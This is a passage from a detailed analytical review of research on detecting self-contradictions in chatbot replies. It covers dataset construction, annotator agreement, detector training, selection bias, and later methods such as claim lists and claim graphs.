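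The 2023 pilot had found a similar but less certain effect. Four models each gave two replies to every conversation. When the question came straight after the statement, 46 of 100 selected conversations produced at least one contradiction, compared with 29 of 100 random ones. When the two were three messages apart, the figures were 38 and 26, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2023 paper suggests that random questions led to contradictions fairly often because people in these conversations tend to explore a topic in depth, so many of the random questions were follow-ups too. If so, both pilots understate how much more likely follow-up questions are than other questions to produce a contradiction.

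### From 59,000 conversations to 34,800 replies

The conversations came from Multi-Session Chat, a collection in which people talk as acquaintances about a wide range of topics. Sato and colleagues cut these into about 59,000 stretches ending in a question, and kept the 4,350 with the highest FQness:

- 3,250 in which the question came straight after the statement.
- 1,000 in which it came three messages after.
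- 100 in which it came five messages after.

The distances are odd numbers because the two speakers alternate and the question has to come from the other speaker. *Automatic Evaluation of Consistency in Dialogue System Responses* (Sato, 2024), a doctoral thesis that describes the same collection, gives two reasons for including so few conversations at a distance of five. Longer conversations cost more to label, and contradictions seemed to be rarer in them. In the pilot, contradictions were rarer at a distance of five when the questions were random. Among the high-FQness questions, however, at least three workers saw a contradiction in 7.1% of replies at a distance of five, the same share as at a distance of one, and in 11.6% at a distance of three. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain why the collection has so many more conversations at a distance of one.

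People wrote every message in these conversations, including the statements that the models later contradicted. Each model had to reply as the speaker who had made the statement. In the studies by Li and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, the chatbot contradicted words it had produced itself. Sato and colleagues' design has the advantage that all the models face exactly the same conversations, but a model may treat its own words differently from a stranger's.

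The eight models were Plato-2, Plato-XL, 3-billion-parameter versions of BlenderBot 1, 2 and 3, a 30-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, Opt-66B and ChatGPT. ChatGPT was missing from the pilot because OpenAI had not yet released an API for it. All eight are now several generations old.

Each model generated 100 candidate replies to each conversation, about 3.5 million in total. Sato and colleagues used top-p sampling, which picks each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. They set p to 0.5, well below the usual 0.9, so that the candidates would be replies the model might plausibly give. Nie and colleagues' DECODE-trained detector then scored how likely each candidate was to contradict the earlier statement. For each model and conversation, Sato and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring candidate, which left 34,800 replies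 for people to read.

This made labelling far more productive, but it also affected which replies entered the collection. Every reply in it, contradictory or not, is the one out of 100 candidates that a particular detector scored as most likely to be a contradiction. If a chatbot produced a contradiction that this detector scored low, a higher-scoring candidate would usually have taken its place.

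### How people labelled the replies

Sato and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Candidates first judged 21 replies with obvious answers, and only those who made at most one mistake could continue. Each task consisted of 40 replies, eight for each of five conversations. Three workers judged every reply, comparing it only with the statement that the question followed up on. A reply that agreed with this statement but contradicted something else in the conversation would count as consistent.

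A reply received the label "contradictory" if at least two of the three workers saw a contradiction, and "not contradictory" if none did. Sato and colleagues dropped replies that exactly one worker had flagged. They also report that all three workers agreed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one had seen a contradiction, which makes it possible to estimate how the votes fell:

| Workers who saw a contradiction | Replies | Label |
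|---|---|---|
| None | 17,271 | Not contradictory |
| One | about 7,000 | Dropped |
| Two | about 5,200 | Contradictory |
| Three | about 5,300 | Contradictory |

Under this rule, a reply was kept if workers voted two to one that it was contradictory, but not if they voted two to one that it wasn't. As a result, about half of the contradictions had one worker who disagreed, while the workers were unanimous about all the other replies. The collection also lacks the replies, about a fifth of the total, that only a minority of readers would object to, though a deployed chatbot will presumably produce such replies too.

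The trial run had used a looser rule. Its workers used a five-point scale with an undecided midpoint, and a reply counted as a contradiction if at least one worker thought it was and no more than one thought it wasn't. One worker's judgment could therefore be enough if another worker was undecided.

### Agreement between the workers

Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the groups of three workers, was 0.405 for questions straight after the statement, 0.465 at a distance of three and 0.408 at a distance of five. The estimated votes above give a similar kappa for all the replies together. Any two workers agreed about 77% of the time, and chance would have produced 57% agreement, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.46.

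Sato and colleagues describe this agreement as a "substantial level of consensus", given how hard contradictions are to identify, and take it as a sign of a high-quality collection. On the scale that most researchers use, which the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", and two of the three scores barely reach that range. Sato's thesis calls a kappa of 0.63 "reasonably high" in another experiment, where people judged whether replies were appropriate.

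The remaining labels are more dependable than these scores suggest, because the scores include replies that Sato and colleagues later dropped. Without those replies, the estimated votes would give a kappa of about 0.71, which is a better guide to how far to trust a label in the finished collection. But this figure overstates how well the workers agreed, because dropping the replies removed many of their disagreements. Kappa for all the replies is therefore the better guide to how clearly people can see contradictions in chatbot messages.

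### The finished collection

The collection contains 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 others. By distance, they divide as follows:

| Messages from statement to question | Contradictory | Not contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,108 | 12,471 |
| 3 | 2,175 | 4,378 |
| 5 | 220 | 422 |

More than three quarters of the contradictions therefore conflict with the message immediately before the question. The collection has only 220 contradictions at a distance of five and none beyond that, so it is of little use for studying chatbots that forget things over a long conversation.

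The models contributed very unequally:

| Model | Contradictory | Not contradictory | Contradictory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato-2 | 1,074 | 2,444 | 31% |
| Plato-XL | 1,176 | 2,278 | 34% |
| BlenderBot 1 (3B) | 1,667 | 1,665 | 50% |
| BlenderBot 2 (3B) | 1,956 | 1,413 | 58% |
| BlenderBot 3 (3B) | 1,860 | 1,507 | 55% |
| BlenderBot 3 (30B) | 1,160 | 2,285 | 34% |
| Opt-66B | 1,497 | 1,994 | 43% |
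| ChatGPT | 113 | 3,685 | 3% |

### Why these shares are not contradiction rates

In the collection, 38% of the replies are contradictory, far more than anyone chatting with these models would have seen. Dropping the disputed replies raised the rate somewhat, since the 10,503 contradictions are only 30% of the 34,800 replies that people read. Selecting conversations for high FQness also raised it.

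Choosing the most suspicious of 100 candidate replies probably mattered most. If a model contradicts itself in only 1% of its replies to a certain question, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is a contradiction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A perfect detector would find it every time, so the model would appear to contradict itself 63% of the time. The actual effect was smaller because the real detector made many mistakes and many of the candidates must have resembled each other.

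The pilot gives an idea of how much choosing the most suspicious candidate raised the contradiction rate, because there the researchers kept each model's most probable candidate instead. If three of the ten workers had judged each reply, with the same two-vote rule, about 3% to 6% of the replies to high-FQness questions would have counted as contradictory, compared with 1% to 2% for random questions. The workers and the exact mix of conversations differed from those in the main collection, but a rise from around 5% to 30% is too large for these differences to be the main explanation.

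The shares are also an unreliable way to rank the models, because a model that writes 100 varied candidates gives the detector more chances to find a contradiction than one that writes nearly the same reply 100 times. ChatGPT's 113 contradictions are 2.6% of its 4,350 replies. If its candidates were almost identical, the 2.6% is best compared with the 3% to 6% that the other models averaged in the pilot, and its lead is much smaller than it looks in the table. If its candidates were as varied as theirs, it was far more consistent than any of them. Either way, ChatGPT wrote only about 1% of the contradictions in the collection, so nearly all of them are mistakes by older and weaker chatbots.

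## What the large collection showed, and how far to trust it

Sato and colleagues used the collection to look for features that chatbots' contradictions share, and then to train a detector. A DECODE-trained detector had picked the replies for people to label, and almost every result depends partly on that selection.

### Contradictions within a single message

Sato and colleagues drew 50 contradictory replies from each model and counted how many also contained an inconsistency within the reply itself. None of ChatGPT's 50 replies had one, and neither did any of 200 human-written contradictions from DECODE. Among the other models, the counts ranged from 4 (8%) for Plato-2 to 12 (24%) for the smaller BlenderBot 3.

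The differences between the seven older models mean little, because chance could easily produce that range in samples of 50 if all seven shared the overall rate of 14%. Chance is a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's zero, since a model with a true rate of 14% would score zero in a sample of 50 less than once in a thousand times. ChatGPT's true rate could still be a few per cent.

The overall figure is close to what Zheng and colleagues found with two Chinese chatbots, where 12% of the contradictions in *CDCONV* and 16% of those in ordinary conversations were within one message. This agreement makes the figure more believable, which matters because one author of the English study did all the counting. The true share may be higher, because the collection's labels leave out replies that contradicted themselves but agreed with the statement the question followed up on.

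The zero for human-written messages reflects the task more than it reflects people, because someone trying to contradict an earlier message has no reason to contradict the new one too. The result still matters for training detectors, because a detector trained only on DECODE probably gets no examples of replies in which one half agrees with the earlier statement and the other half denies it.

### Are chatbots' contradictions more ambiguous?

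When at least one worker saw a contradiction in a chatbot's reply, the other two agreed in 30.4% of cases. Sato and colleagues report a corresponding figure of 78.4% for DECODE's human-written messages. They suggest that chatbots tend to write replies that can be read as either consistent or contradictory, like the one about being called back for an interview.

The 78.4% figure appears to rest on a misprint. Nie and colleagues' table of verification results lists 6,214 unanimous cases but gives their share as 65.28%. That share fits 4,121 cases, the number of verified contradictions they report elsewhere. Using 4,121 lowers the figure to 70.7% and the gap from 48 percentage points to 40.

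Some of the remaining gap comes from the mix of messages the workers read. People wrote every message in the DECODE check to be a contradiction, whereas most of the chatbots' replies were probably consistent. When one worker flags a consistent reply by mistake, the other two will seldom flag it too, so these mistaken flags lower the rate of unanimity even if no reply is ambiguous.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that 32% of the chatbots' replies were contradictions, and that each worker recognised 78% of those and mistakenly flagged 10% of the sound replies. These figures reproduce the workers' votes almost exactly, and imply that about four in five of the replies flagged by only one worker were sound. If the same workers had read only the contradictions, all three would have flagged about 48% of the replies that at least one of them flagged. Mixing sound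 replies with contradictions would therefore account for about 17 of the 40 points.

The model has three adjustable parameters and the votes supply only three independent numbers, so the good fit is not evidence that the model is right. The model also treats all contradictions as equally easy to spot, which they aren't. But the fit shows that the votes could look like this even if no replies were ambiguous.

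The other 23 points could come from ambiguity, differences between the two groups of workers, or the fact that people usually make a contradiction obvious when asked to write one. Accidental contradictions by people would be a fairer comparison, but neither study collected any. Choosing the most suspicious of 100 candidates may also have brought in more borderline replies than a chatbot would normally send. Some chatbot contradictions are clearly ambiguous, but the 30.4% doesn't show how many, or that chatbots are worse than people in this respect.

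### What sets off a contradiction

The eight models replied to the same conversations, so the collection can show whether some conversations are difficult for all of them. Sato's thesis reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.098, barely above chance, for the models' agreement on which conversations produced a contradiction. This is lower than the correlation of about 0.2 estimated earlier from the conversations that produced no contradictions, partly because kappa counts differences in the models' overall contradiction rates as disagreement. Whether a model contradicted itself therefore depended mostly on factors specific to that model or that reply.

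Sato and colleagues then looked for features of the question that went with more contradictions. They tested individual words, and also dialogue acts, which are labels for what a sentence does, such as asking or thanking. They counted a feature as a trigger if the average number of contradictions among the eight replies was higher with it than without it, at the 1% level in a one-sided test. Three features that passed are:

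| Feature of the message with the question | Conversations with it | Contradictions per eight replies, with it | Without it | Difference in standard deviations (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative yes–no question | 193 | 2.77 | 2.41 | 0.21 |
| The word "how" | 764 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| Statement of fact | 2,118 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 0.08 |

A declarative yes–no question, such as "You play the piano?", has the word order of a statement. The last column uses a standard deviation of about 1.7 contradictions per conversation, which follows from the kappa of 0.098.

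These effects are small. If "how" questions had been no riskier than others, the collection would have had about 160 fewer contradictions out of 10,503. The same calculation gives about 70 for declarative questions and 275 for statements, so the three together account for at most 5% of the contradictions. In *CDCONV*, by comparison, changing the kind of user message raised one chatbot's contradiction rate from 17.5% to 68.7%.

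The number of tests is another reason for caution. The labelling scheme has 42 dialogue acts. If none of them made any difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would pass at the 1% level, and a 7% chance that two or more would. The averages in the table give p-values of about 0.002 for declarative questions and 0.006 for statements. Neither would pass a standard correction for 42 tests, which would require a p-value of about 0.001. The word "how" has a p-value of about 0.001, but Sato and colleagues don't say how many words they tried. It would pass a correction for 20 words but not for 200.

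Errors in the labels have the opposite effect. A model trained on transcripts of telephone calls assigned the dialogue acts. It was right about 80% of the time on other calls and may have done worse on typed chat. Random mislabelling makes two groups look more alike than they are, so the real differences between dialogue acts could be larger than those in the table.

Sato and colleagues offer a reason for each trigger. A declarative question asks the chatbot to confirm something it has already said, and the models may not have recognised this. That fits the earlier studies, in which chatbots often went wrong when asked about the same fact again. When the other speaker states a fact, a model may take it as its own, as in the exchange about snow and rain. This is plausible, but a message with a statement as well as a question is also likely to be longer, and the comparison doesn't separate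 the effect of the statement from the effect of length. For "how" questions, the researchers think the models struggled to explain a method or an extent while staying consistent.

The result for "how" questions may also reflect the variety of possible answers, since "How did you get into painting?" has many more natural answers than a yes–no question. If the 100 candidates varied more after "how" questions, the detector would have found more contradictions even if each candidate was no more likely to be one. Labelling one ordinary reply per question, as in the pilot, would avoid this problem.

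### Training a detector on chatbots' own contradictions

For their main experiment, Sato and colleagues trained one version of the language model RoBERTa on human-written contradictions and another on model-generated ones. Each training set had 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 non-contradictory messages. They drew the human-written examples at random from DECODE. Both versions compared a reply with one earlier message, as in the pairwise design.

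To test whether a detector would work on a chatbot absent from its training data, the researchers trained eight versions on the model-generated data. For each version, they left out one of the eight chatbots and tested on 100 contradictory and 100 non-contradictory replies from it. They also removed every training example that came from the same conversations as the test replies.

The replies in these tests still came from the same source as the training data. For a harder test, the researchers collected replies to questions from two other sets of conversations, Topical-Chat and DailyDialog, and the questions did not have to be follow-ups. For each set, they collected 50 contradictory and 50 non-contradictory replies from each of the seven older models. They left out ChatGPT because it contradicted itself so rarely that finding enough examples would have cost too much. The last two tests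 were Nie and colleagues' main test of human-written contradictions and their human–bot test.

Besides the two main detectors, Sato and colleagues trained several others on older data. This table includes the most informative ones, with averages calculated from the published scores:

| Training data | Human-written | Same source (average of 8) | Other conversations (average of 14) | Human–bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
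| DECODE | 95.2% | 59.4% | 58.8% | 74.9% |
| Model-generated | 84.2% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| All of DECODE (15,605 contradictions) | 95.8% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 82.9% |
| Photo captions and general text | 77.7% | 63.0% | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| Mixture including DECODE | 93.5% | 64.3% | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| The same mixture without DECODE | 85.6% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 77.1% |

Every detector was trained on the same amount of data, except the one trained on all of DECODE. Random guessing would score 50% on every test.

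On replies from the same source, the DECODE-trained detector scored between 54.0% and 65.5%, depending on the chatbot, and the detector trained on model-generated data scored between 69.0% and 80.0%. The second detector also did better on every chatbot in the other conversations. Sato and colleagues conclude that human-written contradictions are a poor substitute for the ones chatbots produce.

The new detector's 84.2% on human-written contradictions is impressive given that its training data lacked the stylistic cues that probably help DECODE-trained detectors on this test. It still scored more than six points higher than the detector trained on captions and general text.

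### The selection problem

The DECODE-trained detector was at a disadvantage in most of these tests because a very similar detector had selected the replies, choosing the candidate it rated most contradictory. This was true of both the main collection and the two other sets of conversations.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of a chatbot's sound replies. If the chatbot writes 100 independent sound candidates, there is a 99.4% chance that the detector will flag at least one. The candidate with the highest score, which people then read and label as sound, will almost always be a false alarm. On a test made of such replies, the detector would seem to wrongly flag nearly every sound reply, although its real error rate is 5%. In practice, candidates resemble each other, so the effect is weaker.

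The selection also affects the contradictory half of the test, because the contradictions that reach the labellers tend to be ones the detector catches. But this raises the detector's score little if it also flags most of the sound replies. A detector that flags every reply scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The published numbers fit this account. In a separate analysis, Sato and colleagues compared the two detectors on about 7,200 contradictions, which included the test contradictions and others set aside during training. The DECODE-trained detector caught at least 4,378 of them, or 61%. If it caught a similar share of the test contradictions alone, its average score of 59.4% means it also flagged at least 42% of the sound replies. By the estimate given earlier, Nie and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged only about 5% of the sound conversations in the balanced human–bot test.

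The results for detectors trained on other data are also what one would expect if tests built from selected replies penalise detectors that resemble the one that selected them, though the differences are small. The detector trained only on photo captions and general text scored 3.6 points higher than the DECODE-trained one on replies from the same source, though it scored lower on both tests built by Nie and colleagues. Adding DECODE to the mixture of older data helped slightly on the human–bot test but not on the replies that the detector had selected.

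Other language tasks have the same problem. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied test sets that researchers had made harder with the help of a particular model. When people had written examples to defeat a model, all models tended to score lower, but the targeted model's scores fell disproportionately.

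Selection against DECODE probably doesn't explain all of the new detector's advantage. On replies from the same source, the new detector scored 74.9%, ten points more than the detector trained on the mixture without DECODE, which wasn't directly linked to the selecting detector. But this comparison isn't entirely fair either, because all these detectors started from the same language model and may raise some of the same false alarms. Only the new detector had been trained on replies that looked contradictory but weren't, with labels from the same group of workers.

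The human–bot test avoids the problem, because people marked the contradictions while chatting and no detector chose the replies. On this test, with equal amounts of training data, the new detector's lead over the DECODE-trained one shrinks from more than 15 points to 3.8, or about 29 of the 764 conversations. The new detector is level with the one trained on a mixture of older data. Retraining could change the ranking, since the eight versions of the new detector ranged from 81.9% to 87.1% on the human-written test.

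Trained on all of DECODE, the older approach won by 4.2 points. Doubling the human-written data raised its score by 8 points on the human–bot test, but by only about 2 on each group of selected replies.

Sato and colleagues explain this reversal differently. The human–bot conversations and some of those in DECODE are between strangers meeting for the first time, whereas the new collection used conversations between acquaintances. DECODE would therefore resemble the human–bot test more closely than it resembles the new collection. This may well be part of the reason, but the published results can't separate it from the selection problem, since both would make DECODE-trained detectors score better on the human–bot test than on the others.

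One way to tell the possible causes apart would be to test the DECODE-trained detectors on conversations between acquaintances, using replies that no detector had chosen, such as the 3,500 from the pilot. If they did much better on those than on the main collection, selection would be the main cause. Sato and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The human–bot result is currently the best guide to how much the new data helps, and it suggests a modest gain for the same number of examples. A developer who wants a detector for these older chatbots would probably do best to train on both collections, a combination the study doesn't include.

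### Did the new detector learn to handle ambiguity?

Sato and colleagues compared about 1,375 contradictions that the new detector caught and the DECODE-trained detector missed with 4,378 that both caught. Only two of the three workers had judged the response contradictory in 51.3% of the first group, compared with 43.3% of the second. They take this as evidence that the new detector was better at recognising ambiguous contradictions.

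The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't explain much of the improvement. In the same data, the DECODE-trained detector missed 27% of the disputed contradictions that the new one caught, and 21% of the unanimous ones. Nearly half of the contradictions that only the new detector caught were cases that all three workers had found clear. A split vote can also mean that one worker was careless. And contradictions that people find hard to spot are likely to be hard for any detector, so the weaker of two detectors would tend to miss more of them whatever the stronger one had learned.

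Most of these contradictions came from data that the researchers had used to decide when to stop training the new detector and which version to keep. This gives the detector a slight advantage, so the comparison is not fully independent.

### How long the collection stays useful

ChatGPT wrote only 113 of the contradictions in the collection, and a sample of 50 of them contained no inconsistencies within a single utterance, which Sato and colleagues had identified as characteristic of chatbots' mistakes. The collection therefore mainly shows how chatbots from about 2020 to 2022 contradicted themselves. ChatGPT, the newest model in it, already did so less often and in different ways.

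The new detector carried over to ChatGPT to some extent, scoring 79.0% on its replies without having trained on any of them. This was the detector's second-best result across the eight models. But the test used 100 of the 113 contradictions available, leaving only 13 for closer study. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the detector might struggle with newer models.

Repeating the exercise with better chatbots would be expensive. At ChatGPT's rate of 2.6%, collecting 1,000 contradictions would take about 38,500 labelled replies, even if each were the most suspicious of 100 candidates. That is more than people read for the entire collection. A model that contradicted itself a tenth as often would require ten times as many. Studying current models therefore requires either questions much more likely to produce contradictions or a cheaper way to label the replies.

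Lewis and colleagues used 250 contradictory and 250 sound conversations from the collection to test their fact-checking method, which splits a chatbot's messages into separate claims and keeps a running list of them. They compared it with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to label messages directly. When given the conversation as well as the list, their method did better than the judge with four of the five language models they tried, mainly because it detected contradictions it had missed with the list alone. For one strong model, adding the conversation raised F1 by 61.2 points. Removing the list also worsened results for most models, especially the weaker ones.

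Detecting contradictions was still difficult. One configuration had a recall of 94.4% but a precision of only 51.9%. Half of the 500 conversations were contradictory, so it flagged about 455 in total, including nearly nine in ten of the sound ones. Its F1 score was about 67%, the same as a program would get by flagging every conversation.

The selection problem also affects these results. A judge that raises many false alarms on these 250 sound replies might raise fewer on replies that no detector had selected, so this test may understate its precision even for a set with the same balance. In addition, one worker dissented on about half of the contradictions, and a judge that agreed with the dissenter would be marked wrong.

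## Can automatic detectors and language-model judges find contradictions?

Sato and colleagues ran most of their tests on replies that a detector had helped to choose, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors work in ordinary conversation. The 1,634 ABC-Eval messages that two annotators labelled are a better test.

### Detectors and ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, Finch and colleagues used these messages to compare a DECODE-trained detector with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), both now obsolete. They gave ChatGPT the conversation so far, one new chatbot message and the definition of one kind of error, and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering yes or no. They refined these instructions on the practice conversations used to train the human annotators. They left out the examples that had helped the annotators because adding them made ChatGPT less accurate.

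The F1 scores below are published averages over the two annotators, and the matches, precision and recall follow from them and the number of messages flagged:

| | Messages flagged | Matches with an annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-contradiction** | | | | | |
| DECODE-trained detector | 215 | 49 | 23% | 48% | 31.1% |
| ChatGPT | 250 | 36 | 15% | 36% | 20.7% |
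| The other annotator | 101 | 45 | 44% | 44% | 44.3% |
| **Partner contradiction** | | | | | |
| ChatGPT | 79 | 21 | 27% | 14% | 18.6% |
| The other annotator | 151 | 74 | 49% | 49% | 48.8% |

ChatGPT matched more self-contradictions than the roughly 15 expected from flagging 250 messages at random. But it flagged far too many messages as self-contradictions and far too few as partner contradictions. The researchers knew of no existing detector for partner contradictions to compare it with. ChatGPT's main advantage was its price, about $0.02 per conversation for each label, compared with at least $0.29 for a person.

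The DECODE-trained detector had about the same precision as in Nie and colleagues' conversations but much lower recall (48% compared with 74%). One reason may be that one of the four chatbots, Blender-Decode, had already used a DECODE-trained detector to filter its own replies, so its remaining contradictions would mostly be ones that such a detector misses. The selection problem therefore affects even this test to some extent.

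To see where ChatGPT went wrong, Finch and colleagues read its reasoning in 40 disagreements with the annotators for each of nine kinds of error. The most common problem, in 23% of cases, was a lack of everyday knowledge. For example, ChatGPT did not flag a chatbot's reply that wished the user a wonderful trip just after the user had said they had no trip planned. In 14% of cases it failed to account for something earlier in the conversation, and in another 14% it applied the definition of the error too broadly.

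ChatGPT also confused the speakers in 4% of cases. In one conversation, the user said that things were opening up again after the pandemic. ChatGPT attributed this to the chatbot, so when the chatbot asked how long the pandemic would last, ChatGPT marked the question as a self-contradiction. These percentages cover all nine kinds of error, so they don't show which problem matters most for contradictions. Some of the disagreements must have been the annotators' mistakes, given how often the annotators disagreed with each other.

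### What a perfect detector would score

A perfect detector would score higher than the 44.3% agreement between the two annotators, but far below 100%.

Suppose the annotators never marked a consistent message as a contradiction, but each missed many contradictions independently of the other. Their low overlap would then mean that each caught only 44% of the contradictions and that there were about 228 in all. A perfect detector would flag all 228, but each annotator would have marked only about 101 of them. Scored against either annotator's labels, the detector would have 100% recall, 44% precision and an F1 of 61%.

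If the annotators instead found every contradiction but also marked some sound messages by mistake, only the 45 or so messages that both annotators marked would be contradictions. A perfect detector would then have 100% precision and about 45% recall, and its F1 would again be about 61%. If the annotators made both kinds of mistake, its F1 could be at most 67%. The same calculation for partner contradictions gives 66% to 70%.

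The DECODE-trained detector's 31.1% is therefore about half of what was achievable. The calculation assumes that the annotators made mistakes independently. If both annotators tended to miss the same subtle contradictions, a detector would score lower for finding them.

### Rewriting messages so that they stand alone

Several later methods try to supply the context that a pairwise detector lacks. Suppose a chatbot says that it has only one brother, and later that its brother lives out of town. The user then asks whether the brother ever feeds the chatbot's cat, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, he lives in the city."

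A pairwise detector compares this reply with each of the chatbot's two earlier messages. Its input leaves out the user's question, which is needed to tell who "he" is. In *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting* (2022), Jin and colleagues trained a model to rewrite each of the chatbot's messages before detection, replacing pronouns and restoring whatever the speaker left out. The reply above would become "Yes, my brother feeds the cat. My brother lives in the city." They found that rewriting improved detection.

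Rewriting doesn't help with the number of brothers, however. If the chatbot had first said it had *two* brothers, the conversation could be consistent, because one might live out of town and the other in the city. Neither version of the first message conflicts with the reply by itself, and the two messages about where the brother lives are the same in both versions. A pairwise detector goes by its highest-scoring pair, so it will give the same answer to both conversations and be wrong about one of them.

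### Detecting, explaining and repairing

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, used language models that read the whole conversation at once. Their method has three steps:

1. A model says whether the conversation contains a contradiction.
2. It explains which statements conflict and why.
3. A model uses the explanation to rewrite the later statement, or both statements and anything between them that no longer fits.

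ChatGPT wrote 6,130 short conversations containing contradictions, each with an explanation, to train and test the models. A similar number of consistent conversations came from two public collections. The test set had 1,291 contradictory conversations and 1,437 consistent ones.

Further training on this data raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 63.8% to 97.4%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 49.9% to 96.9%. The share of their explanations that closely matched the reference explanation rose from 11% to 87% for Mistral and from 24% to 80% for Llama 3.

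These results probably overstate how well the models learned to find contradictions. ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory conversations and none of the others, so a model could have scored well by recognising ChatGPT's style. DECODE has a milder form of this weakness, because only the last message of each conversation differs in origin. A fairer test would have ChatGPT write the consistent conversations too.

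The repair results have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues' own detector, trained on the same data, found contradictions in 49% of the conversations before the repairs and in 4–5% after the best ones. Nie and colleagues' re-ranking experiment showed that such a count can greatly understate the contradictions that remain. Rewriting both statements is also of little use in a live conversation, because the user has already read the first one.

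### Keeping a list of claims

A detector can also keep a record of what the chatbot has said. Lewis and colleagues designed VISTA mainly to check chatbots' answers against reference documents, but its list of earlier claims can also reveal self-contradictions. For each chatbot message, a language model does the following:

1. It splits the message into single claims, using the conversation so far to work out what pronouns refer to. It also spells out what the message takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the chatbot knew.
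2. It checks each claim against the reference document, if there is one, and the list of earlier claims. It marks the claim as verified or unverifiable.
3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into those that the evidence contradicts, those that lack evidence, opinions and personal statements, and admissions of not knowing.
4. It adds verified claims, opinions and personal statements to the list, and discards the rest.

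In the conversation about the cat, the list would contain the claims that the chatbot has only one brother and that he lives out of town. Together, these conflict with the new claim that its brother lives in the city. Unlike a pairwise detector, VISTA therefore has the information to distinguish the one-brother conversation from the two-brother one.

This approach can still fail in its first step. If the model shortens "I only have one brother" to "The assistant has a brother", the two conversations look alike again. Lewis and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their method missed so many contradictions. The sentences "My brother lives out of town" and "My brother lives in the city" are not clearly incompatible in isolation, since the speaker could have two brothers.

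The fourth step causes another problem in casual conversation. Suppose a chatbot says that the last train leaves at 11.40 and later says that it leaves at 10.15. Without a reference document, the first claim lacks evidence, so VISTA would probably discard it. The first claim would then not be on the list when VISTA checks the second.

The obvious remedy is to show the model the whole conversation in steps 2 and 3 as well. Lewis and colleagues did this in their balanced test on Sato and colleagues' data, described earlier. These are the full F1 scores, with a plain LLM judge for comparison:

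| Model | Claim list | Claim list and conversation | Conversation without the list | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6% | 74.6% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 67.0% |

With the list alone, GPT-5 found only 15% of the contradictions, while the older GPT-4o found 62%. Perhaps GPT-5 interpreted the claims more literally and allowed for possibilities such as a second brother. When GPT-5 could see the conversation, adding the list raised its score by only one point, and just asking it whether the message was contradictory worked best. Weaker models may need the list because they have trouble picking out the relevant statement from a conversation. Llama's 67.0% as a plain judge is the score mentioned earlier for flagging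 every message.

A smaller part of the same study suggests that false alarms could be common outside a balanced test. To ensure that their annotators saw some contradictions, Lewis and colleagues chose 20 conversations in which VISTA, running on DeepSeek, had reported one. The annotators labelled 888 claims but agreed on only 8 contradictions. Unless some of VISTA's reports concerned messages that nobody labelled, at least 12 of the 20 were false alarms. Most of these would have been supposed conflicts with a document, so the result is only a rough guide to self-contradiction.

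### Claim graphs

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a language model only to extract claims, and compares them using fixed rules. The model turns each claim into a triple of subject, relation and object, as in Dialogue NLI. It also labels the triple as a statement, advice or a hypothetical, and notes whether the subject can have several such objects at once. A program then adds the triples to a graph, merging subjects whose names have similar meanings, and compares new triples with older ones about the same thing.

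The program first checks whether one claim negates the other, then whether their relations are opposites, such as "increases" and "decreases". Next it checks for different numbers in otherwise similar claims, and finally for two different objects where only one is possible. For example, if a chatbot says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later that it has no effect on metabolic rate, the negation rule applies. The program always reaches the same decision when given the same triples, and it reports both claims and the rule it applied, which makes its decisions easy to check.

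When the user asks for a change, the program ignores the old claim. In Shil and Samui's example, the user replaces a coffee brand's energetic slogan with a relaxing one, and the chatbot is right to use the new one. But the program checks only the user's messages for such changes, so it could still report a contradiction if the chatbot withdrew one of its own statements.

The two brothers would probably also cause problems for the graph. If the chatbot called each of them "my brother", the program would merge them into one and might then report a conflict about where he lives. VISTA's list has the opposite problem when it allows for a second brother who doesn't exist.

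Shil and Samui report an average F1 of 79.8% for SKG-Eval across five kinds of error, compared with 60.4% for a GPT-4o judge that saw the whole conversation. But they tested only six conversations, which they wrote to exercise the program's own rules. Without the negation rule, SKG-Eval's F1 on negations falls from 89% to 41%, well below the judge's 62%. It would presumably do as poorly on contradictions that fit none of its rules.

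Another of their comparisons appears to contain an error. They report that the LLM judge's ranking of six chatbots correlated at 0.73 with the human ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings), but the judge's printed scores give only 0.33. The lower figure would favour SKG-Eval, whose ranking matched the human one exactly, but the discrepancy suggests treating the reported figures with care.

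### Planting subtle contradictions

As judges improve, obvious contradictions no longer distinguish better judges from worse ones. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-5.5 write conversations with subtle flaws in known places. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, in machine learning, medicine or finance. Only one of the two conversations contains a flaw, which is confined to a single assistant message.

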